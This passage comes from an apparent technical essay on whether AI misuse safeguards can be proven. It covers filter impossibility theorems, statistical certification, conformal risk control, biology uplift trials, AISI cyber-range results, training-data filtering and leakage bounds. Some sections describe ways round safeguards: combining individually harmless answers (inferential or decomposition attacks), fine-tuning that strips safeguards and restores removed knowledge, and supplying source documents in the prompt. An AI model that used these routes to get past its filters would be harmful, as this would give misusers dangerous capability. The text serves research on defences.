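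where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A score that starts at zero or above and loses at most a fixed share of itself at each step can't become negative. The allowance is zero at the end, so h(x) is at least zero for the finished output. The software calculates each correction after drawing the noise, so this holds for every possible draw and doesn't need an ε or a δ.

In one test, a robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into place, and the rule limited how jerky its planned movements could be. The ordinary model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode. The steered model never broke it in 100 episodes and did the task equally well, but took 63 milliseconds to make each plan instead of 47.

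However, the software replaces the score in the proof's condition with a straight-line approximation, which makes the problem much easier to solve. For the robot's rule, the true score can be below this approximation but never above it, so a plan could break the limit slightly. Gadginmath and colleagues don't prove a bound on how much these errors add up to over a whole run, so the clean record in the robot test is an experimental result.

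The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. Gadginmath and colleagues tried to keep inappropriate content out of images by using a classifier's confidence as h. This failed several times because the classifier rated some unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the software did not correct them. The method suits limits that someone can write as a formula, such as a maximum acceleration, but nobody has a reliable formula for whether an output helps with an attack.

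### Filters that are too weak

A perfect filter may exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs in polynomial time can tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

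The proofs rely on three assumptions from cryptography:

- One-way functions exist. They are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- Public-key encryption exists. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. They are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers.

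| What the filter checks | What the attacker and the model share | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No key | Any that are much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | A secret key | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions |
| Prompts | The model's public key, which the filter also knows | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
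| Outputs | No outside attacker | Any that run in polynomial time, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Only the first result requires the filter to be weaker than the model. Filters usually are weaker, because operators want them to use little computation. Ball and colleagues also ask why someone with a trusted filter as capable as the model would still use the model. But the gap in computing time has to be wide, because the theorem covers only filters whose running time is below some fixed power of the model's, and that power is less than one. If the power were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took well under a thousand.

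The second and third results hold even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, so they apply to a model that someone has sabotaged. In the result about outputs, harm depends on what happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, if a watermark can survive the rewriting.

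These theorems all prove that models with this weakness exist, not that any commercial model has it. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that no external filter can make an AI system safe, since a filter may work well for one model and fail for another. The theorems also don't settle what a filter could do if it had access to the model's parameters.

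### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

AI systems produced several results in 2026 that could have undermined these assumptions. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It said that the time this takes must grow exponentially with n.

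None of the theorems by Ball and colleagues assumes this hypothesis, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't by itself break one-way functions. An attacker could translate the task of reversing a function into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation usually adds variables. Suppose a key of m bits becomes a problem with m² variables, and an algorithm solves problems with n variables in 2^√n steps. The attack then takes 2^m steps, no better than trying every key. Even with only m variables, it would take 2^√m steps, which still grows faster than any fixed power of m. The function would remain one-way, although users might need longer keys. RSA, a widely used encryption system, has needed longer keys for decades for a similar reason, because algorithms for factoring large numbers also take less than exponential time.

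A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP, and then one-way functions couldn't exist. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists.

The next results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers on the subject at the end of November. One describes a new quantum attack that would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

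This attack doesn't affect the first theorem by Ball and colleagues, because their proof uses an older time-lock puzzle based on the difficulty of factoring. A large quantum computer would break that puzzle, though. Newer puzzles rely on a lattice problem instead. According to the *Initial Assessment* by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic's algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time and works on certain structured lattices. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, so even those lattice problems could remain hard in the sense the theorems need.

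Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Since that move mostly means replacing RSA and similar systems, the findings may bear on the factoring puzzle, but outsiders can't tell yet. Martin says that rumours of a break in RSA itself were false.

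Assuming that one-way functions exist is much safer than assuming that any particular function is one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and cryptographers have many other candidates for one-way functions. If every candidate failed, the proofs of Ball and colleagues would rest on an unsupported assumption, but this wouldn't give anyone a working filter.

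### What a test without failures proves

When nobody can prove that a rule will hold, a developer can still sample answers and limit the failure rate statistically. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The Clopper–Pearson limit is somewhat higher, about 3.7/n, because it allows for error in both directions. The 100 episodes without a violation in the robot test can only bound the violation rate at about 3% per episode. To certify a rate of one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials with no failures.

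The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so passing with one failure would take about 4.7 million trials. The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the limit looks good enough will certify too many bad models.

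Mathematical bounds can reach much smaller probabilities than testing can in practice. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and directly testing for a failure rate that low would take about 27 billion trials. Each trial would also need a new training run, because the guarantee averages over the randomness of training.

*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists estimating such small probabilities as an open problem. The institute is especially concerned about AI systems that might misbehave only in the rare cases where human supervision will fail. A few thousand random prompts would probably include none of those cases. The agenda builds on 2025 work by Wu and Hilton, who study how to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling. Their version of the problem requires a formal description of the inputs, and nobody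 has one for the prompts that chatbot users write.

### Conformal risk control

Developers can also use sampling to choose a filter's settings. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a calibration set of n examples and a loss between 0 and 1 for each. The loss might be 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise. The developer makes the filter stricter until

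(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful answers. The expected loss on the next example is then at most 1%. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where the next example has the worst possible loss. The guarantee requires that the loss never rises as the filter gets stricter. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition.

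This result limits an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, aim for a limit that holds with a chosen confidence for the set the developer actually has. They score each answer with a guardrail, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and the loss is the probability it assigns to the answer being unsafe. From the average loss on N prompts and an allowed chance of error δ, they calculate two upper limits by standard methods and use the lower one. At 95% confidence, an average loss of 2% on 1,000 prompts gives a limit of just over 3%. If the loss is zero on every prompt, the limit at the same confidence is about 3/N, as it is for a test without failures.

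The theorem in *C-SafeGen* is stated as a limit on the risk of a single answer, but the inequalities in its proof limit only the average risk. An average of 1% could mean that every answer carries a small risk, or that one answer in a hundred is certain to be harmful.

A developer who compares many settings and keeps one that passes has to allow for the chance that it passed by luck. Kang and colleagues do this by dividing δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee is wrong, among the settings. With 20 settings and a total δ of 5%, each gets 0.25%, and the upper limit on the failure rate after N tests without a failure rises from about 3/N to 6/N.

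The method also changes how the model writes. After each claim in an answer, the guardrail checks the text so far. If it flags the text, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. In tests on two Llama models with prompts designed to get around their safety training, this method had a lower measured average risk and a lower certified limit on risk than five other approaches. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when the software reused earlier computations. Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

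Kang and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that deleting flagged claims gives the same distribution as discarding every flagged answer and starting over. Suppose an answer opens with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both are harmless. The guardrail accepts everything that follows A but only a tenth of what follows B. If the software discarded whole answers, 91% of the accepted ones would begin with A. Because it deletes only the latest claim, half of the accepted answers still begin with B. The mistake doesn't affect the statistical limit, which depends only on the measured results. But if the guardrail misses some harmful text, the software will keep more of the openings that lead to such text than it would if it discarded whole answers.

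The tests that certified settings used a target average risk of 10%, and every setting stayed below it. A 10% target may be useful for comparing methods, but it is far too high for serious harm. AdvBench, one of the two test collections, has 520 harmful requests, so running each one once without a failure would still leave an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate.

### Changed prompts and missed harm

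A statistical limit on a model's failure rate applies only to the population of prompts that the developer sampled. Suppose 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, which gives a limit of 0.03%, but one prompt in 100,000 uses an odd phrasing on which the model fails half the time. The test will probably include no such prompt, and the limit is correct because the true failure rate is 0.0005%. If someone then posts the phrasing online and a tenth of all prompts come to use it, the failure rate rises to about 5%, more than 150 times the limit, although the model hasn't changed.

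If the developer knew how much the prompts had changed, they could adjust the limit. The failure rate on the new prompts is at most the old limit plus d, the total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions. In the example, d is about 0.1, so the new limit is about 10%. However, nobody can measure d for attacks that don't exist yet.

Even if the population of prompts stays the same, the average failure rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose one prompt in five million comes from someone planning an attack, and the model helps them every time. The overall failure rate is one in five million, so the model would probably pass a test that certifies a failure rate of one in a million.

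Errors by the classifier are harder to notice. In *C-SafeGen*, the same guardrail removes unsafe claims and measures the remaining risk. Suppose a model would give 1,000 harmful answers and the guardrail recognises 990 of them. The software removes those 990, but the guardrail rates the other ten as safe, so the measured risk is close to zero. The same would be true if the guardrail had recognised only 500. The certificate therefore limits how often the guardrail rates the remaining output as unsafe, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

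Human experts could judge a random sample of the final answers instead. The limit would then apply to harm as the experts see it, including harm the guardrail misses. To certify a rate of one in a million, they would have to read about 3 million answers without finding a harmful one. They would have to start again whenever the model or its users changed substantially.

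## Why capability uplift has no comparable guarantee

Experts who read a model's answers can judge only the text, but the fear about serious misuse is that someone will act on it. Capability uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from having the model:

uplift = Pr[person completes the task with the model] − Pr[same person completes it without the model]

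If a model raises someone's chance of success from 2% to 6%, the uplift is four percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which is 3 here.

### What uplift depends on

The same answer can help one person a lot and another not at all. A clear explanation of how to keep human cells alive in a dish won't help a virologist, who already knows how, or someone who has no laboratory. It may help a novice who has a laboratory and several free months. But the novice still has to understand the explanation, find the right materials and keep going after failed attempts, and the model's output doesn't determine whether any of that happens.

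Uplift can also come from several answers combined. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can put together dangerous knowledge from replies that are each acceptable. The paper measures the risk by how much the whole exchange raises the questioner's confidence in the right answer.

An output guarantee, by contrast, starts from a set of unwanted outputs. The explanation of cell culture doesn't belong in any such set, because biology students need it too.

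### The missing reference model

The fact that a person is involved doesn't by itself rule out a proof. Cohen's clean-room theorem covers everything a user does up to the finished work, because the user's actions are post-processing of the model. The same step works here. Let s(M) be the chance that a given person completes the task with the help of model M. If the deployed model satisfies a differential privacy (DP) bound relative to some reference model, then

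s(deployed) ≤ e^ε · s(reference) + δ

This limits uplift only if the reference model gives the person hardly any help.

Suppose someone has a 5% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with the deployed model. DP compares that model with one trained on the same data minus one record. Thousands of textbooks, papers and web pages explain how to grow cells, so a model trained on all but one of them would also raise the person's chance to 20%. Even if ε and δ were zero, the bound would allow the whole uplift of 15 percentage points.

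Extending the guarantee to all the sources at once doesn't work either, because group privacy multiplies ε by the number of sources. VaultGemma's guarantee already gives no protection for a group of thirteen sequences. DP training is also designed to preserve what many records have in common, which includes basic laboratory technique.

The developer could instead choose a reference model trained without any biology, so that s(reference) is 5%. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the deployed model can raise the person's chance to at most 5.5%. But the bound applies to every set of outputs, so the deployed model would also have to answer students' biology questions almost exactly as the reference model does. A larger ε allows more useful biology answers but also more uplift. With a reference chance of 5%, the bound reaches 100% when ε is 3.

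Copying is easier to bound because a model that never saw a novel has almost no chance of printing a page of it, so multiplying that chance by even a huge factor can leave the risk negligible. A person who might succeed at a task without the model has a baseline chance of several per cent, and multiplying that by the same factor gives no useful bound. For a much harder task, such as a novice making a weapon unaided, the baseline may be tiny. The developer would then need evidence that the chance stays tiny when the novice has the reference model, and no theorem provides this.

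### Training without the hazardous material

Developers can build something close to the ignorant model by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

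O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

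Filtering gives the same guarantee for the documents it removes as retraining without them, with ε and δ at zero for the whole collection. That guarantee doesn't determine what a model can learn from the documents that remain. O'Brien and colleagues had to test this, and they note that a stronger attack than theirs could extract more.

Filtering training data may not prevent every kind of bad behaviour. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, and earlier studies found that filtering sometimes made models less robust in these respects.

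### How removed knowledge returns

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, and several hundred steps of further training can undo most of them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same amount of training on ordinary Wikipedia text. That Wikipedia training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

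Someone who has the right text can overcome this resistance cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50. Getting the text may be much harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to become the main obstacle for an attacker.

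An attacker can get around the filter even more simply by supplying documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. The uplift from such an attack may be small, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it. A model that explains the paper step by step would still add something, but these multiple-choice tests can't measure how much.

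A model might also infer the missing facts from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues tested a version of this with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and checked their predictions of mutation effects against laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.124 across 31 viral experiments, while results for other proteins barely changed. Training on the removed sequences restored the ability for less than $80.

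Training on permitted data restored part of the filtered model's lost capability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained it on mutation experiments with non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind.

Other results from the same experiments favour filtering. Removing only some families of viruses mostly affected predictions for those families, so the models didn't rebuild much from related families. Larger models also lost more than smaller ones, though one might expect them to fill gaps better. But retroviruses accounted for most of the losses, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they warn that nobody can yet convert such scores into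 a risk of harm. A general assistant that can reason through a problem in words may also rebuild more of what was removed than a protein model can.

### Controlled trials in biology

A novice can learn a task for the first time only once, either with a model or without one, so researchers randomly assign people to two groups and compare averages. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet. Half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

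| Result | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row, the main outcome, reflects four people in one group and five in the other. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The cell culture result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the group with models finished that task about six days sooner on average.

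Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this type by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 monitored steps. However, the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

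These numbers describe an average for one group of novices using models from mid-2025. The trial found no evidence that the benefit in cell culture depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models. But 84% of the participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. It also can't rule out a small uplift. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to reliably detect an increase from 5% to 6%.

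Tests at a computer are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten novices without a scientific background for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with programming experience for longer coding tasks. Most of the second group did only one task each. Such a study can measure whether a model helps novices answer biology questions, but the laboratory trial suggests that this poorly predicts what they can do in a laboratory. Participants in that trial had models that performed strongly on biology benchmarks, and most still failed.

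### The cyber range results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests what models can do without a person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

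| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Progress has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's older range, a small and weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

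GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this range is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Its rate against a real company could be much lower. Zorz lists the main differences: the network had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, one Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

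These results are evidence of what the models can do alone, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which both Astra models meet, also concerns what a model can do alone. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

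Still, a model that can do a whole task alone may give a novice enormous uplift. Someone with no hacking skill who could run GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would go from almost no chance of succeeding on this range to roughly the model's own success rate. A skilled team that could break in anyway would mainly save time and money.

Each success proves that a model can solve the range, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it can't, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might have changed the outcome.

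The range results also suggest a limit to filtering. According to AISI, the models devised new techniques, built their own tools and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Deleting every description of a known attack would leave that knowledge in place, and a model without it couldn't help defend a network either.

### World models and proofs

Some researchers think much stronger guarantees are possible. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which aims at proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that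 it doesn't.

This approach addresses one objection to output guarantees, because the specification can refer to harm instead of a list of forbidden texts. It is most promising where engineers already understand the system's surroundings well. The robot arm that had to move smoothly is a simple example, and power grids and factory equipment might also suit this approach.

To limit uplift, the world model would have to include the user. It could allow for any background knowledge the user might have, as DP does. But then the user might lack only one ordinary fact, such as the temperature at which cells grow, and any generative model that supplied that fact would violate the specification. Dwork's proof about privacy relies on a similar case, in which someone needs only the national average to work out one woman's height.

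The other option is to describe what real users know and how well they work. That description would have to predict whether a novice will contaminate a cell culture or give up after the third failure, and the laboratory trial shows that even good benchmarks predict such things poorly. The proof would hold for the users as described, and only experiments could show whether real users match the description.

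Supporters can reply that an imperfect world model may be good enough if it errs on the side of caution, and that AI systems could help build it. AI can help with the proofs, since it has become very good at writing machine-checkable ones. But a model cautious enough to cover every capable user again faces the problem of the user who lacks only one fact. The specification is also difficult, because rules about the meaning or effect of text are usually undecidable.

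### Claims narrow enough to prove

Guarantees are easier to prove for the equipment a person would need to act on the model's advice. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order could have a rule to refuse any sequence that shares 50 consecutive letters with an entry on a fixed list. A program can always determine whether a sequence breaks this rule, so engineers could prove that the machine's software applies it to every order. The proof would hold no matter how much an AI model had helped the customer. It wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, other suppliers' machines, or hardware tampering.

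A developer could also combine a measurement with a proof. Suppose trials showed that novices succeed at most 5% of the time with a filtered model, and the developer proved that a second model stays within ε = 0.5 of the filtered one over a whole session. The novices' chance of success with the second model would then be at most 8.2%. The developer wouldn't need a new trial for the second model, but the two models have to be very similar, and the limit depends on whether the people in the trial resemble the people who would misuse the model.

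A system can be checked most completely when it has a short list of possible outputs. If a museum's chatbot can only choose among 400 prepared answers, experts can read them all, and a simple program can ensure that visitors never see anything else. Visitors could learn nothing dangerous from the chatbot's text that they couldn't learn from the list, so the experts can judge the list as a whole, including what its answers reveal in combination.

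Limiting a model to a short list of approved outputs isn't enough to prevent capability uplift if the choice between them depends on dangerous knowledge. The answers "yes" and "no" are harmless by themselves, but someone who asks a system that gives only those answers 40 questions about a weapon design can use them to distinguish among about a trillion possibilities.

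## Bounding what answers reveal about a forbidden subject

A user can work out something dangerous from forty "yes" or "no" answers, so a guarantee against misuse has to limit what a person learns from all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues proposed such a guarantee in 2024, the closest anyone has come to a counterpart of differential privacy (DP) for misuse. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves in an abstract setting that individually harmless parts can be harmful in combination.

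Glukhov and colleagues use the term inferential adversary for someone who tries to work out forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. Unlike someone using a jailbreak, an inferential adversary doesn't need a forbidden output, which a filter might catch. In one test, they used a small model to question Llama 3.1 70B through filters that blocked flagged prompts and answers, then gave the small model a multiple-choice test related to hazardous biology. By the measure described below, the small model gained about twice as much knowledge this way as it did from a standard automated jailbreak.

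### Leakage as a change in belief

Suppose a user gives the forbidden answer a probability of p before talking to the model and p′ afterwards. The impermissible information leakage, in bits, is

p′ · log₂(p′/p)

A response that raises the probability a user assigns to an answer from 10% to 90% leaks 2.9 bits. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies the probability by the same factor but leaks only 0.03 bits, because the user still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong.

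If a question has several forbidden answers, such as every working version of a piece of malware, their leakages are added together. Glukhov and colleagues average leakage over the model's possible replies. A system provides (k, ε) information censorship for a forbidden question if the average leakage is at most ε bits for every choice of k prompts and every starting belief in an agreed set. This ε is measured in bits and isn't comparable with the ε of DP.

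Information censorship compares what a user knows after a conversation with what they knew before it, whereas DP compares two models. This revives Dalenius's 1977 goal for databases, but only for listed questions and with an allowance of ε. Dwork proved that no useful database could fully meet the original goal.

Impermissible leakage resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another, but mutual information counts every change in belief. If an attacker who considers four answers equally likely becomes certain of a harmless wrong one, that adds as much to the mutual information as learning the forbidden answer would, but nothing to the impermissible leakage. A provider may therefore leave an attacker certain of a wrong answer.

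### Adding up over many answers

Nobody can check every possible set of k prompts, so a provider would want to check single answers and add up the results. If no single answer leaks more than ε bits, Glukhov and colleagues give the bound

leakage of k answers ≤ kε + dependence between the answers

The dependence term measures how many bits each reply shares with the earlier replies, given the true answer to the forbidden question. It is zero if the replies are independent of each other given the true answer, which includes the case where the true answer alone determines every reply.

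A coin toss shows why the bound needs the dependence term. Suppose the secret is heads or tails, one reply gives the result of a toss, and another tells the user whether the secret matches it. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, so kε is zero, but together they reveal all of it, which is one bit. The dependence term accounts for that bit. Any fact the user doesn't know can replace the coin toss, so the term can be positive even for a model whose replies aren't random.

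The published proof doesn't quite establish this bound. Its last step sums over all answers to the forbidden question, which is correct for mutual information, but leakage includes only the forbidden ones. Suppose a user assigns the one forbidden answer a probability of 1/8. If it is true, the model replies "yes" to one question and "no" to another. If it is false, the model replies "yes" to both or "no" to both, with equal probability. Each reply leaks 0.10 bits, and the dependence term is zero because the replies are fixed when the forbidden answer is true. The bound is therefore 0.21 bits. But a "yes" followed by a "no" proves that the forbidden answer is true, so the average leakage is 1/8 · log₂8, or 0.375 bits. A provider can avoid the problem by using ordinary mutual information throughout, since it is never smaller than the leakage, but this gives up the allowance for wrong answers.

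The theorem also treats the prompts as fixed in advance, while real users choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, allow for this and calculate how many questions an attacker needs. If no answer leaks more than I bits, whatever the user has learned so far, then finding a secret with K equally likely values, with a chance of error e, takes at least

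((1 − e) · log₂K − 1) / I

questions. For a six-digit code and 0.01 bits per answer, a 90% chance of success takes about 1,700 questions. Their main formula, log₂(1/e)/I, isn't valid in general. A model that simply states a one-bit secret leaves no error after one question, but for an error of 0.1% the formula requires ten. In their experiments on seven models, the number of questions an adaptive attack needed did fall roughly in inverse proportion to the estimated leakage.

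### Answering at random

To keep each answer within ε, Glukhov and colleagues use randomised response, the idea behind the survey in which people sometimes answer a sensitive question falsely. Let L be the largest average leakage that any single prompt could cause. For each prompt, the software returns the model's real answer with probability

t = ε/L

and otherwise returns an empty string. (If L is below ε, it always returns the real answer.) The software decides at random without looking at the answer, so an empty string leaks nothing. The average leakage is then at most t · L, which is ε.

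Suppose a company has secretly chosen one of four equally likely sites for a factory. All four count as forbidden answers, and one frank reply would reveal the right one, so L is log₂4, or 2 bits. The provider allows 1 bit over 100 questions, which is 0.01 bits per question. If the dependence term is zero, the model may answer with probability 0.01/2, or 0.5%, which is an average of one question in 200.

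Even this gives only modest protection, because the limit applies to an average. Someone who asks for the site 100 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one real answer. Including lucky guesses, their chance of naming the site rises from 25% to 55%, yet the average leakage is 0.79 bits, which is within the allowance. To keep the chance of a real answer below one in a million over 100 questions, the model could give a real answer to only one question in 100 million.

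### The cost in usefulness

Honest users of this system also get an answer only 0.5% of the time. A provider could refuse honest users less often by calculating a separate L for each prompt, so that a request for a cake recipe always gets an answer. The proof still holds if the probability of answering depends only on the prompt.

No method can avoid the cost where honest and forbidden questions overlap. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if a system limits each answer to ε, the amount an honest user learns from one answer is at most the sum of

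- ε,
- the uncertainty about the user's own question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one, and
- what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

Suppose a student's question has eight equally likely answers, or 3 bits of uncertainty. If the question is about French history, forbidden knowledge of chemistry wouldn't help answer it, so the second term is the full 3 bits and the theorem sets no real limit. If the question is about one step of the forbidden procedure, knowing the procedure would settle it, so the second term is zero. With an ε of 0.01, the student can then learn at most 0.01 bits plus the third term. The limit that applies is the lowest one over all forbidden questions and starting beliefs, so adding to the list can lower the limit but never raise it.

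Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning might one day provide information censorship, but only if the method comes with a guarantee. In their tests, a Llama model still leaked information after unlearning.

### What the provider has to know

The guarantee requires a list of forbidden questions, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the set of harmful intentions as unknowable in advance. Adding every borderline question to the list wouldn't help, because whether a model should refuse one depends on who is asking and why, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues.

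The provider also has to know what users believe beforehand. If the agreed set of beliefs leaves out those of someone who has narrowed a problem down to two options, the guarantee doesn't cover that person, but if it includes the beliefs of everyone like that, many ordinary facts become leaks. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) examines the similar problem of whether publishing a document would let readers infer protected facts by combining it with what is already widely known. Existing techniques gave some protection, but a system's ability to make such inferences may not predict how well it can prevent them.

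The user's beliefs also matter because the proofs work only if leakage is averaged over the replies the user expects. Suppose a user gives the single forbidden answer a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the model would state it if it were true. The average leakage is then only 0.00002 bits, because the user hardly expects that reply. The provider therefore has to account for users who already find the answer plausible, even if no real user does.

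Finding L means searching every possible prompt. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, analyse the simpler task of deciding whether any prompt makes a model leak. For a model without randomness, checking whether a given prompt leaks is quick. But certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for every model unless P equals NP. Certification is fast for some restricted designs, and a particular model may be easier to certify than the worst case.

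Testing a sample of prompts can miss leaks. Feng and Stiller studied 30 combinations of a model and a planted secret, and in each one the model leaked the secret on at least one of 4,096 prompts. Testing 256 of those prompts at random would miss every leak in 41% of the combinations on average. Testing all 4,096 would find them, so if a system accepts only a short list of prompts, its worst case can be known by testing every prompt on the list.

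The limit of k questions also has to apply to each person, not each account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that without a reliable way to link accounts, stronger protection can require refusing more harmless requests.

### Secrets narrow enough to protect

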